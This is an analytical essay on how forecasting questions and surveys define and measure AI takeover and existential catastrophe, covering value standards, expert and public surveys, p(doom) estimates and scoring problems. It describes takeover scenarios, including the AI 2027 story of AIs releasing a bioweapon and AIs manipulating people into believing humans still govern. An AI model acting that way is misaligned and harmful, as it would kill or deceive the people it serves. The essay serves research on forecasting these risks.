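Apart from extinction, none of the six bad outcomes has to last. The study's main question required a collapse to continue for a million years, but the survey counted a halving of the population even if humanity recovered within a century. The survey also didn't specify how long well-being had to stay below 4. G doesn't meet the main question's definition, but it counts as bad in the survey if AI causes the collapse and the population halves.

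This difference matters more with a longer deadline, because a collapse that people can recover from has many more chances to happen in a thousand years than in 77. The skeptics also thought such a collapse was more likely than an existential catastrophe. Some of the increase from 0.12% to 30% must come from dropping the permanence clause, although the survey can't show how much.

In practice, a million-year clause excludes almost everything except extinction. If 10,000 people survived a collapse and their numbers grew by 0.1% a year, there would be more than a million of them after about 4,600 years, and the collapse would no longer meet the population test. Even if survivors had only a 0.1% chance of recovering in any given century, the chance that they would fail to recover for 10,000 centuries in a row would be

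0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%.

A collapse without extinction could last that long only if something kept preventing recovery, such as hostile AIs or a ruined planet.

Suppose a collapse in 2085 leaves 900,000 people alive in 2100. Nobody could tell then whether this was G or an unrecoverable collapse. The question could resolve as no as soon as the population recovered, but it could resolve as yes only after the survivors had died out or a million years had passed. If no collapse had begun by 2100, it would resolve as no right away. No human alive in the next million years could see the question resolve as yes, so to anyone checking in that time, a forecaster who always said 0% would appear to be right.

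"Permanent" and "unrecoverable" cause the same problem, though they don't specify a number. A dictatorship that had ruled the world for thirty years in 2100 might be F, or it might fall the next year. Anyone settling the question then would have to predict how long the regime would last, so today's forecasters would be forecasting that person's forecast. Replacing "permanent" with a fixed period, such as twenty years, would let people settle the question within a lifetime. But it would count a dictatorship that ended after twenty-five years, and G if recovery took fifty.

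## Which AI futures people judge good or bad

The Forecasting Research Institute warned that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about good and bad futures. Those intuitions conflict, which makes it hard to rewrite the definition to fit them. One skeptic in the 2023 study would usually be upset if a vastly superintelligent AI did not take power. A commenter on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a new class of agents more powerful than us could end up on top, and that this would probably be very bad from our perspective. The commenter was thinking of the history of colonialism and empire, but admitted that the analogy is weak because people get to create the new agents.

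These two people could expect exactly the same events and still disagree about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

### Four standards

The most familiar standard is how long and how well the people alive now will live. The result can depend on when we check, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the ending its authors thought more likely, humans lose any real chance of regaining control in late 2027. The AIs then spend two years building robots and factories, and release a bioweapon in 2030, once they can manage without people. Daniel Filan, interviewing co-author Eli Lifland in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, remarked that 2028 and 2029 seem basically fine for humans. By this standard, the takeover would have looked like a success in 2029.

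Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that misaligned AI would kill everyone, though many of those who wrote the scenario were close to 50% at the time. Like Greenblatt, he expects that keeping people alive would require very little from the AIs, and he suggested the AIs could move everyone to somewhere like Antarctica. The survivors in B might therefore live long, safe lives in a place they didn't choose.

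Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is based on humanity's long-term potential, which depends mostly on people who don't exist yet. By this standard, a comfortable century that ends in permanent stagnation is far worse than a disaster that kills half of humanity and ends in full recovery, because the stagnation destroys nearly all of that potential and the disaster relatively little.

Some people value human self-rule for its own sake and would count losing it as a harm even if the new rulers governed better. People in a colony can get better roads and hospitals from an empire and still want independence. People who value self-rule this way would need little argument to accept Carlsmith's premise that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. By Ord's standard, whether disempowerment is a catastrophe depends on what the AIs would do next.

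Finally, the AIs' own welfare may matter. If they can be happy or suffer, a future full of flourishing AIs might be good even if few humans are left. Blake, a skeptic in the 2023 study, doubted that a superintelligent AI would use its power to consume resources for some narrow purpose, and thought it might instead explore the mysteries of the universe, create beauty or spread love. A moderator replied that these pursuits would also require resources, so an AI with admirable goals could still have reasons to take them from people. Admirable goals also don't guarantee welfare, because an AI might create beautiful things without experiencing anything.

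### Where the verdicts reverse

The table judges four of the example futures by each standard.

| Future | People now alive | Long-term potential | Human self-rule | Welfare of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B. Violent takeover, many survive | Bad for those who die, and survivors may or may not live well | Bad unless the AIs build something valuable | Bad | Could be good |
| C. Peaceful takeover by wealth | Good if people keep enough to live on | Depends on what the AIs build | Bad | Good if they are conscious and thrive |
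| D. Humans defer to AI advisers | Good | Good if the advice is wise | Disputed | Bad if the advisers suffer |
| F. Permanent rule by a few | Depends on the rulers | Bad unless the rulers are unusually wise | Bad for nearly everyone | Bad if the obedient AIs suffer |

People's judgments of C vary the most. Someone who cares about people now alive could see it as one of the best futures on the list, because wealth rises and there is no war. It is about as bad as B to someone who cares about self-rule, since humans end up equally powerless.

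The ranking of C and D can also reverse. D looks better by the three standards that concern humans, because people live well and chose the arrangement. But the AIs in C have rights and property, while those in D spend their existence working for someone else. If AIs can suffer, the comfort of humans in D might depend on the misery of a much larger number of minds.

People who disagree about F may mean different things by self-rule, which can require that everyone has a say or only that the rulers are human.

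The regret test from the earlier discussion of consent can't settle such disagreements, because whether people regret an outcome depends on the standards they already hold.

The hypothetical forecaster from the first section would give a bad future a different chance depending on the standard she used. By the standard of people now alive, the chance is 13% (A, B, G and H), or 17% if the rulers in F are cruel. By the standard of long-term potential, and assuming that the misery in H eventually ends, it is 9% (A, B and F), or 19% if the AIs in C build nothing of value. By the standard of self-rule, it is 19% (A, B, C and F), or 34% if D also counts as a loss. These figures don't include the welfare of the AIs, which could make A less bad or D much worse.

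### Yudkowsky's "okay" outcome

A forecasting question can define success instead of listing disasters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, did this in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money. A future counts as okay only if it achieves at least a fifth of the "maximum attainable cosmopolitan value", measured against a positive Singularity (a transition to superintelligent AI that goes well), and "existing humans don't suffer death or any other awful fates".

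The benchmark for the 20% is a future in which humanity correctly carries out what Yudkowsky calls Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. "Cosmopolitan" suggests that the good lives of minds very unlike ours count too.

Under this definition, an outcome has to do well on both the standard of people now alive and the standard of long-term potential. Self-rule isn't part of the definition. B can't be okay, because many people die. Whether C is okay depends on whether the AIs do something valuable with their wealth. D could easily be okay.

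Some of the answers that traders can bet on show how far this is from a definition of takeover:

- In one, nobody manages to align the AI, but its strange motives happen to lead to a universe full of cheerful, conscious life and an okay outcome for the people who already exist. A question about who holds power would call this a takeover.
- In another, many competing AIs keep each other in check, and humanity survives with a large share of the universe's resources.
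- In a third, civilization crashes before anyone builds powerful AI, and a wiser one replaces it. Yudkowsky made an exception here, so this is okay even if many people now alive die. It resembles G, except that AI doesn't cause the collapse.

Traders gave the first of these a few percent and the second about 1%. They gave the highest probability, 17%, to the answer that something fairly simple "just works", such as training an AI on human-generated data and then teaching it to be nice and generous to weaker entities. These percentages assume an okay outcome, so they don't show how likely traders think an okay outcome is.

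### Why 20%?

In an online discussion of the market, one reader asked why 20% of the maximum should be okay and 0.00002% should not. If a few billion galaxies are within reach, even the smaller share would be several hundred galaxies. One person replied that both shares feel infinite to us now, but people who received the smaller one would notice that they could have had a million times more. Another reply compared the situation to playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, where staying alive without winning the lottery is an okay outcome.

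Part of the disagreement is about how value grows with resources. In a 2025 series of essays on better futures, Forethought distinguished "easygoing" moral views, on which a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best feasible one, from "fussy" views, on which most futures fall far short of it. One way to tell them apart is by how much the achievable value varies with the available resources.

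As an invented example, suppose that people use a share *r* of all reachable resources well and that nothing else has value. On a fussy view, the fraction of attainable value might simply be *r*. On an easygoing view, it might be

r / (r + 10⁻¹⁰),

which rises very quickly at first and then levels off. Greenblatt thought AIs might leave humans about a billionth of all resources after a takeover. On the fussy view, that achieves a billionth of attainable value. On the easygoing view, it achieves 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹⁰), or about 91%.

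Yudkowsky's 20% requirement is therefore much harder to meet on some views than on others. Humans would have to use a fifth of all resources well on the fussy view, but only one forty-billionth on the easygoing view. Someone with the easygoing view would call C okay as long as people lived decently, while someone with the fussy view would call it a nearly total loss unless the AIs' own projects were valuable.

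### Surviving and still falling short

The 2025 essays also argue that humanity could avoid extinction and takeover and still miss most of what a good future could contain. One reason is that the value of a future may depend on several factors that multiply together. These could include how people treat digital minds, how they use resources in space, and whether they have the right idea of what makes a life go well. If so, doing badly on any one factor is enough to lose most of the value, however well things go otherwise. A future that scored 60% on each of five factors would achieve only

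0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

of what was possible, even though it might look good on every factor taken alone.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 80%, that a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, and that futures without one achieve 20% of attainable value on average. The expected value is then 0.8 × 20%, or 16% of the maximum. Preventing every catastrophe would raise it to 20%. Raising the average value of futures without a catastrophe from 20% to 30% would bring it to 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. For this forecaster, a question about catastrophe leaves out the larger problem, which is the low value of the futures that avoid one.

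The argument depends on the fussy view being right. On the easygoing view, a civilization that survives with some freedom and comfort has probably already achieved most of what matters, so the forecaster's 20% would be far too low. Many people would also count it against the fussy view that it treats a galaxy of happy people as a near-total failure.

It is also hard to forecast what share of attainable value a future would achieve. One person stopped partway through predicting the value of various futures because they couldn't tell whose values to use. They considered their own and some average of what all humans would want after reflection. Whoever resolves the question would have the same problem, and two honest judges could look at the same world and report 2% and 90%.

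### Whether people expect AI to do good

Surveys more often ask people what they expect from AI than how they would judge a particular future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026. In that survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted that AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive.

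This doesn't mean that most experts think takeover is unlikely, or that they would welcome it. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing most of humanity and a 90% chance of making life somewhat better might answer "somewhat positive", because that is the most likely result. Someone with the same beliefs who also weighs how good or bad each result would be might answer "very negative". The 20-year limit also excludes slower stories such as C if the AIs take until 2080 to acquire most of the wealth.

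Some of the survey's narrower questions are closer to what divides people about D:

| Effect on people's ability to | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve problems | 72.7% expect improvement | 69.8% expect improvement | 48.6% expect improvement |
| Make difficult decisions | 58.3% expect improvement | Not reported in the summary | 36.9% expect improvement, 39% expect decline |
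| Form meaningful relationships | 68.4% expect decline | 50.9% expect decline | 66.7% expect decline |

A majority of experts expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions, while the public is split. If AI weakened people's judgment, they might rely on AI advisers because they could no longer manage without them, which would make D look more like a loss of self-rule. If AI improved people's judgment, they would be better able to decide how much to delegate. But nobody asked panelists whether they wanted AIs to make decisions for society, which is quite different from AIs helping people make better decisions themselves.

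The same survey collected forecasts of how large AI's impact will be on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. Among people who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

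These forecasts cover how much AI will matter, not whether its effects will be good or bad. A and D could both be at level 10. A rise in the average could reflect growing hope, growing fear or both.

### Health and wealth without happiness

Two months later, the panel forecast some of the possible benefits, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, include these median expert forecasts:

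| Measure | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | About 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert expects advanced economies, which have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The forecast for developing economies is close to 6%, roughly their growth rate in the 2000s. Some forecasters thought that AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty for poorer ones.

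Forecasters expect life satisfaction to hardly change. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025. Most of the median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, and none exceeds 6.1 in any scenario. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the global average. Some also thought AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose", or that only some people would share in the new wealth.

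Rapid progress looks very good if a question measures life expectancy, but it makes almost no difference to life satisfaction. The eleven-outcome survey from 2023 used a similar scale, and a world average of 5.5 or 6 would fall in its middle band, from 4 to 8, with or without ten more years of life. The newer average is taken across people, while the 2023 survey used the median country.

The panel also forecast how much American chatbot users would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median forecast from experts and superforecasters was about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. The same forecasters expect people to value AI highly but feel about as satisfied as before. Both can be true, because people can depend heavily on a tool and hate to lose it without being happier than earlier generations were. The payment people would require is therefore not reliable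 evidence that they are better off.

Even a simple count of lives doesn't clearly show whether rapid progress would be good or bad. In the panel's previous wave, assuming rapid progress raised the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 from 2% to 10%. With 8 billion people, the extra 8 percentage points amount to at least 64 million expected deaths. If the gap of 1.15 million disease deaths a year in 2050 lasted until 2100, rapid progress would prevent about 58 million deaths from the three diseases. The two totals are similar, but the comparison is crude because it treats medians as one person's beliefs, uses the smallest catastrophe that counts, and leaves out other diseases and the extra decade of life expectancy.

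By the standard of long-term potential, the comparison is much less even, because a catastrophe could affect every later generation if humanity never recovered.

### How people rate concerns and catastrophes

Clearer Thinking, an organization that publishes studies of psychology and decision-making, recruited 403 people through its online platform and asked them to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, including the energy and water use of data centers and children's access to inappropriate content. The median participant's average rating was 2.63 out of 4, between "somewhat concerned" and "moderately concerned", and three-quarters of participants averaged above 2.

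This average is of little use to someone writing a question about takeover. One person could score 2.5 by answering 2 to half the list and 3 to the rest, and another by answering 4 to half and 1 to the rest. The second person might be terrified of losing control to AI or not care about it at all. People who sign up for online studies may also differ from the general public.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how bad people think extinction would be, in experiments with roughly 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was a greater loss than the step from 80% dead to extinction, evidently because they cared mainly about the people who would die. When the researchers told participants that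 survivors would go on to a very long and very good future, many more thought extinction was uniquely bad.

Most people, then, seem to judge a future first by what happens to people now alive, and to consider humanity's long-term potential important when someone draws attention to it. This makes the million-year collapse a poor match for what people ordinarily fear. A threshold of half or 60% of humanity would be closer, since most participants would consider an especially deadly version of B to be nearly as bad as A.

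But the bad outcomes in these experiments all involved mass death, so the results can't show what people think of C or D, where nobody has to die, or whether they would rather live under human dictators than under AIs.

### What a study of takeover futures would need

None of these surveys asked people to sort takeover futures into good and bad. A study that did would have to separate takeover, violence and human misery, which nearly always occur together in stories about AI.

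One design would vary five features independently:

- whether many people die;
- whether people agreed to the change;
- whether the survivors live well;
- whether AIs or a few humans hold power;
- whether the AIs are conscious and happy.

Five features with two versions each give 2⁵ = 32 possible futures. If 1,600 people each rated four of them, every future would get 200 ratings. Some combinations would be strange, such as human dictators whom everyone freely chose, but they would help show which feature people care about. If ratings fell sharply whenever AIs held power, even when nobody died and everyone had agreed, that would be evidence that people value self-rule in itself.

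A study of takeover should leave the word "takeover" out of its descriptions of futures, because the word biases people before they have read the details. The length of the descriptions could also affect the results. Clearer Thinking randomly assigned about half its participants to one-sentence definitions and the other half to fuller descriptions, and a study of takeover could do the same to test this. Some participants should also rate each future before and after reading about its long-run consequences, because such information mattered a lot in the experiments on extinction.

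Researchers would need to ask how good a future is separately from how likely it is. Otherwise someone who thinks conscious AI is impossible might rate every future with happy AIs as bad because they don't believe the description. If the study also asked for probabilities, it should divide good and bad futures equally finely, because people give more total probability to a category when it is split into many specific stories. Yudkowsky attached a warning about this to his market.

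Experts and superforecasters should answer the same questions as the public. If an expert and a member of the public give C the same probability but rate it very differently, they disagree about values, and new evidence about how fast AI is improving wouldn't bring them closer.

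## Vague wording, strict criteria and who decides the answer

People who disagree about whether C is a disaster will also disagree about whether it counts as "disempowerment". A question writer can let respondents interpret such a word themselves or replace it with criteria that a stranger could check. An undefined word covers more of what people care about, but two people with the same beliefs may give very different answers. Strict criteria should make their answers more similar, but may leave out most of what worries people.

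The hypothetical forecaster from the first section would answer 2% under the 2023 study's strict definition of existential catastrophe, and so would anyone who shared her beliefs. If someone asked her about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment", she could fairly answer 5% (counting A and B), 15% (adding C), 30% (adding D) or 34% (adding F).

The Forecasting Research Institute chose strict criteria only after failing to make Ord's definition workable. To judge whether an event destroyed humanity's potential, a resolver would have to compare what happened with what could have happened, which no one can observe. A dystopia is a little easier to judge, because a question writer could list features such as forced labor or the abolition of elections. But the resolver would still have to decide how many features are enough and whether people could ever escape.

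### What loose wording measures

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people let the organizers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

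The respondents' written comments show that they were not all answering the same question:

- One did not count a future as disempowerment if what humans would want on reflection still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.
- Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought that a disempowered humanity might still have a good future.
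- A third used the word only for futures where humanity loses control and few or none of its values survive. This respondent excluded a deliberate handover to AI successors that keep many of those values.
- A fourth found the term hard to define, and asked how far most of us control what we spend our time doing even today.

D is probably not disempowerment for the first and third respondents, but it could be for the second. F is unclear for everyone. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing people from taking over with AI, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Many of them therefore had something like F in mind. The rulers in that case would be human, and the published results don't show how many respondents counted it as human disempowerment.

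Some of the spread from 14% to 50% must therefore come from different readings of the question and some from different beliefs about AI, but we can't tell from the survey how much comes from each.

Critics also objected to who answered the survey. One argued that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, and guessed that this cluster represents maybe 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The same critic said widely read memos by prominent people had recommended that the community give priority to AI-enabled human takeover, so the survey partly amplified views that were already prominent. An organizer accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested, because many attendees probably answered before reading them. Another critic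 thought any meeting of this size includes too many people who aren't really leaders for the average answer to represent the views of "AI safety leaders".

These criticisms would apply even if the question had been perfectly clear, because a better definition would have shown what these 59 people believed, but not what AI researchers or forecasters in general believed.

### Four wordings for AI researchers

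AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has tested the effect of wording directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey asked all of them how good or bad the long-run effects would be of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants divided 100% probability among five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each also received one of three more direct questions.

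| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

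The median probability of a catastrophe caused by humans losing control of AI was twice the median for a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general. The second category includes the first, so nobody should give the first a higher probability. But different people answered the two questions, and the share giving at least 10% differed by only four percentage points, which could be chance. The median doubled because many people answer such questions in round numbers. When about half of a group says 5% or less and half says 10% or more, a small difference in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

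The same thing may have happened over time. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median for the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. With the three direct wordings combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023 if we weight each wording by its number of answers. A headline saying that researchers' fears had doubled would therefore be misleading, even though the median did double.

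The 2024 survey had a 10% response rate. After removing people they had invited by mistake, the researchers analyzed answers from 1,580 people. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts recruits from.

The other wordings also make the answers harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues noticed that the answers about extremely bad effects were close to those about extinction and disempowerment, and suggested that respondents mostly had the same outcomes in mind. That may be right, but a researcher who thinks C would be pleasant to live in could call it "on balance good" in the first question and still count it as severe disempowerment in the second.

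The wording "similarly permanent and severe" is also stricter than the phrase in the leaders' survey, where disempowerment only has to be permanent. The leaders' median was 25% and the researchers' was 10%, but part of the difference could come from the word "severe". The date and the choice of respondents also differed.

Journalists and reviewers sometimes get details wrong or leave them out when they repeat such results. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 5% medians from 2023 as means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gave a mean of 14.4% for the version of the question with a 100-year limit and described it as extinction risk, leaving out disempowerment. Someone who read only these two accounts could conclude that researchers had put the average risk of extinction within 100 years at both 5% and 14.4%.

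Answers are even harder to interpret when a question asks for agreement instead of a probability. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, in which 36% of 327 respondents agreed it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Two people who both give this a 1% chance could disagree about whether that makes it plausible.

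Survey respondents can be much less likely to mention existential risk when the question is open-ended. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named it as their main concern. This is consistent with a median estimate of 10%, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more from day to day about fake videos or unemployment.

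### Dates depend on wording too

The form of the answer can matter as much as the definition. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked some participants for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and asked others for its probability by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The displacement question in the Forecasting Research Institute's study asked only for a year, so its answers might have been much later if participants had given probabilities instead.

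Participants also gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. One possibility is that the occupation version first asked people to think about particular jobs, such as surgery, and to name one that would be among the last to be automated. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

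*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 gap to show how much framing matters. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, so anyone who compared its version with another survey's would be comparing different events.

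### P(doom)

In conversation, people in AI often ask for someone's "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, without defining the catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, notes that some people mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. It reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and around 20% from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, gave no number but said doom was a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. That comparison can't be turned into a probability without his estimate for a nuclear holocaust.

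These figures usually come without a deadline. Axios reported that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put his p(doom) at 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In the same month, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported a more specific figure, with Hinton saying that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

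If both figures are his considered beliefs, only 0 to 10 percentage points are left for everything else that "doom" might include, such as extinction after 2036, a collapse with survivors, or a takeover that leaves people alive. He would have to think that extinction by 2036 makes up at least half of the danger. More likely, he didn't intend the numbers to fit together. Hinton has said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

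The specific figure is more useful because it includes both an event and a deadline. Other well-known estimates include only the event. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded with current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, but the article gives no date for either estimate.

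### Statistics and panels

Strict criteria need a person or a source to apply them, and the simplest choice is a published statistic. In its 2026 survey of catastrophic risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much money people would report losing to cyber-enabled crime. The FBI had reported nearly $21 billion for 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone will be able to check these forecasts against the FBI's figure.

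But the number counts only reported losses, which could fall while actual losses rose if AI-run frauds became so good that victims never noticed them. Tracking takeover is harder, because no agency publishes a figure for who holds power. An index of democracy would not work, because in D every country could keep its elections, courts and free press, and therefore its score, while politicians of every party followed the same AI advisers.

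Expert panels can judge things that no one measures, as the 2023 study's panel of US economists would for "powerful AI". A forecaster then has to predict the economists' judgment as well as the technology. If she thinks AI will pass the test in 2050 but economists will take ten years to accept it, she should answer 2060. The study's 60% cutoff also means that a single vote can decide the result. In a panel of 50, the answer would be yes with 31 votes and no with 30.

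A panel works best when the event it judges doesn't affect its members, but a takeover might. In B, the panelists may be dead. In C, they may work for universities that AIs own, and in F, the rulers may have appointed them. A report of no takeover under those conditions would be weak evidence, but the criteria would treat it as final.

### Councils and later agreement

A resolution council, which gives its best judgment, is more flexible than strict criteria. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, uses one for questions such as how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI between 2024 and 2040. China will probably not publish the total, but a council with a few weeks and some money could produce a reasonable estimate.

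The list also marks some questions as unresolvable, or too difficult to be worth resolving. One is about the risk of extinction or permanent takeover from the first training run that uses 10 times as much computing power as GPT-4, or 100 times, and so on up to 100,000. A council could give an answer, but as the list notes, this would defeat the purpose a little, because the council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. If the training run went ahead and nothing happened, the council still wouldn't know whether the risk had been 0.01% or 10%.

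Another question on the list asks how much the risk of takeover by 2123 would change if AI could do all cognitive work by 2040 instead of 2065. Only one of those scenarios can happen, so the council could never observe both.

The line between the two kinds of question is "fairly arbitrary" and depends on the platform. Metaculus asks for explicit and rigorous rules, while Manifold lets people ask nearly anything. Insisting on rigor leaves a platform with few questions about takeover, but a looser platform will have many whose answers depend on whoever wrote them.

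Respondents can also decide the answer themselves, as in the displacement question. This lets them use a vague idea consistently, because the same person interprets it when forecasting and when judging the outcome. But nobody can score the answers without tracking respondents down decades later, and if AIs manipulated people in D into believing that humans were still in charge, those people would not agree that displacement had happened.

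### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Researchers can avoid choosing a judge by asking forecasters to predict what a group of their peers will say. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and the result led to a dispute.

The researchers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked experts what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts said 23% would choose "rapid". The report originally presented this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. A footnote described a different question, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

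The pseudonymous blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that one person should give different answers to these three questions. The table uses a similar example, in which someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely.

| Question | Assumption about the panel | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | None | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 90% likely if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 36% |
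| What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 85% of them if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 35% |

The 36% is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, the chance that the panel correctly picks "rapid" plus the chance that it wrongly does. The 35% comes from the same kind of calculation. But 35% is the best answer only if the researchers penalize the square of the error, as they did, because the average of the possible results minimizes that penalty. If they had penalized the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share the forecaster considers most likely.

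We can also run the example backwards. If a forecaster with these assumptions about the panel answered 23%, the chance *p* that she gives to rapid progress solves

0.85p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23,

which makes *p* about 5%. A reader of the original report would have thought it was 23%. With other assumptions, the true figure could be higher than 23%, so nobody can recover the experts' beliefs from the published answer.

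It is also unclear which question the experts thought they were answering. The full question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what it was asking for. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario was too ambitious. A panelist who expected less progress than any of the three scenarios described would still have to treat "slow" as the best match.

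The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended its approach. If people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, researchers can't score a question that asks this directly, but they can still score one about how panelists vote. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will say progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say separates his own view from the panel's and lets researchers reward him for accuracy. Karger also pointed out that the question was one of several pieces of evidence for the report's main findings.

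titotal accepted that the report as a whole survived, but not that one question could separate the two views. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel could expect a 50% chance that it votes "rapid". So could one who thinks the panelists will answer at random. titotal recommended asking people directly what they believe, and adding scoreable questions about how the panel would vote.

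A takeover question would need both parts even more, because experts differ about whether D is a takeover. A forecast that 30% of a panel will report a takeover in 2060 could mean that takeover is unlikely, or that D is nearly certain and 30% of the panel will call it a takeover.

### When nobody is left to settle the question

Even a perfectly clear question gives weak incentives if a yes means that everyone is dead. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, takes the difference between a forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no) and squares it, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction has probability *p* and reports *q*. On an ordinary question, her expected penalty is

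p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when *q* = *p*, so honesty is her best policy. If nobody can score a yes, the first term disappears and only (1 − p)q² remains. This is smallest when *q* = 0, whatever she believes. Someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely would expect a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 for saying so and none for saying 0%.

Markets have the same problem. A share that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its buyer, because nobody could spend the dollar. But its price might stay above zero, because traders also gain little by correcting a price that is too high. If the market put extinction by 2100 at 10%, a trader who was sure it wouldn't happen could buy the opposite share for 90 cents now and get $1 in 74 years. That is a return of about 0.14% a year, less than almost any savings account would pay.

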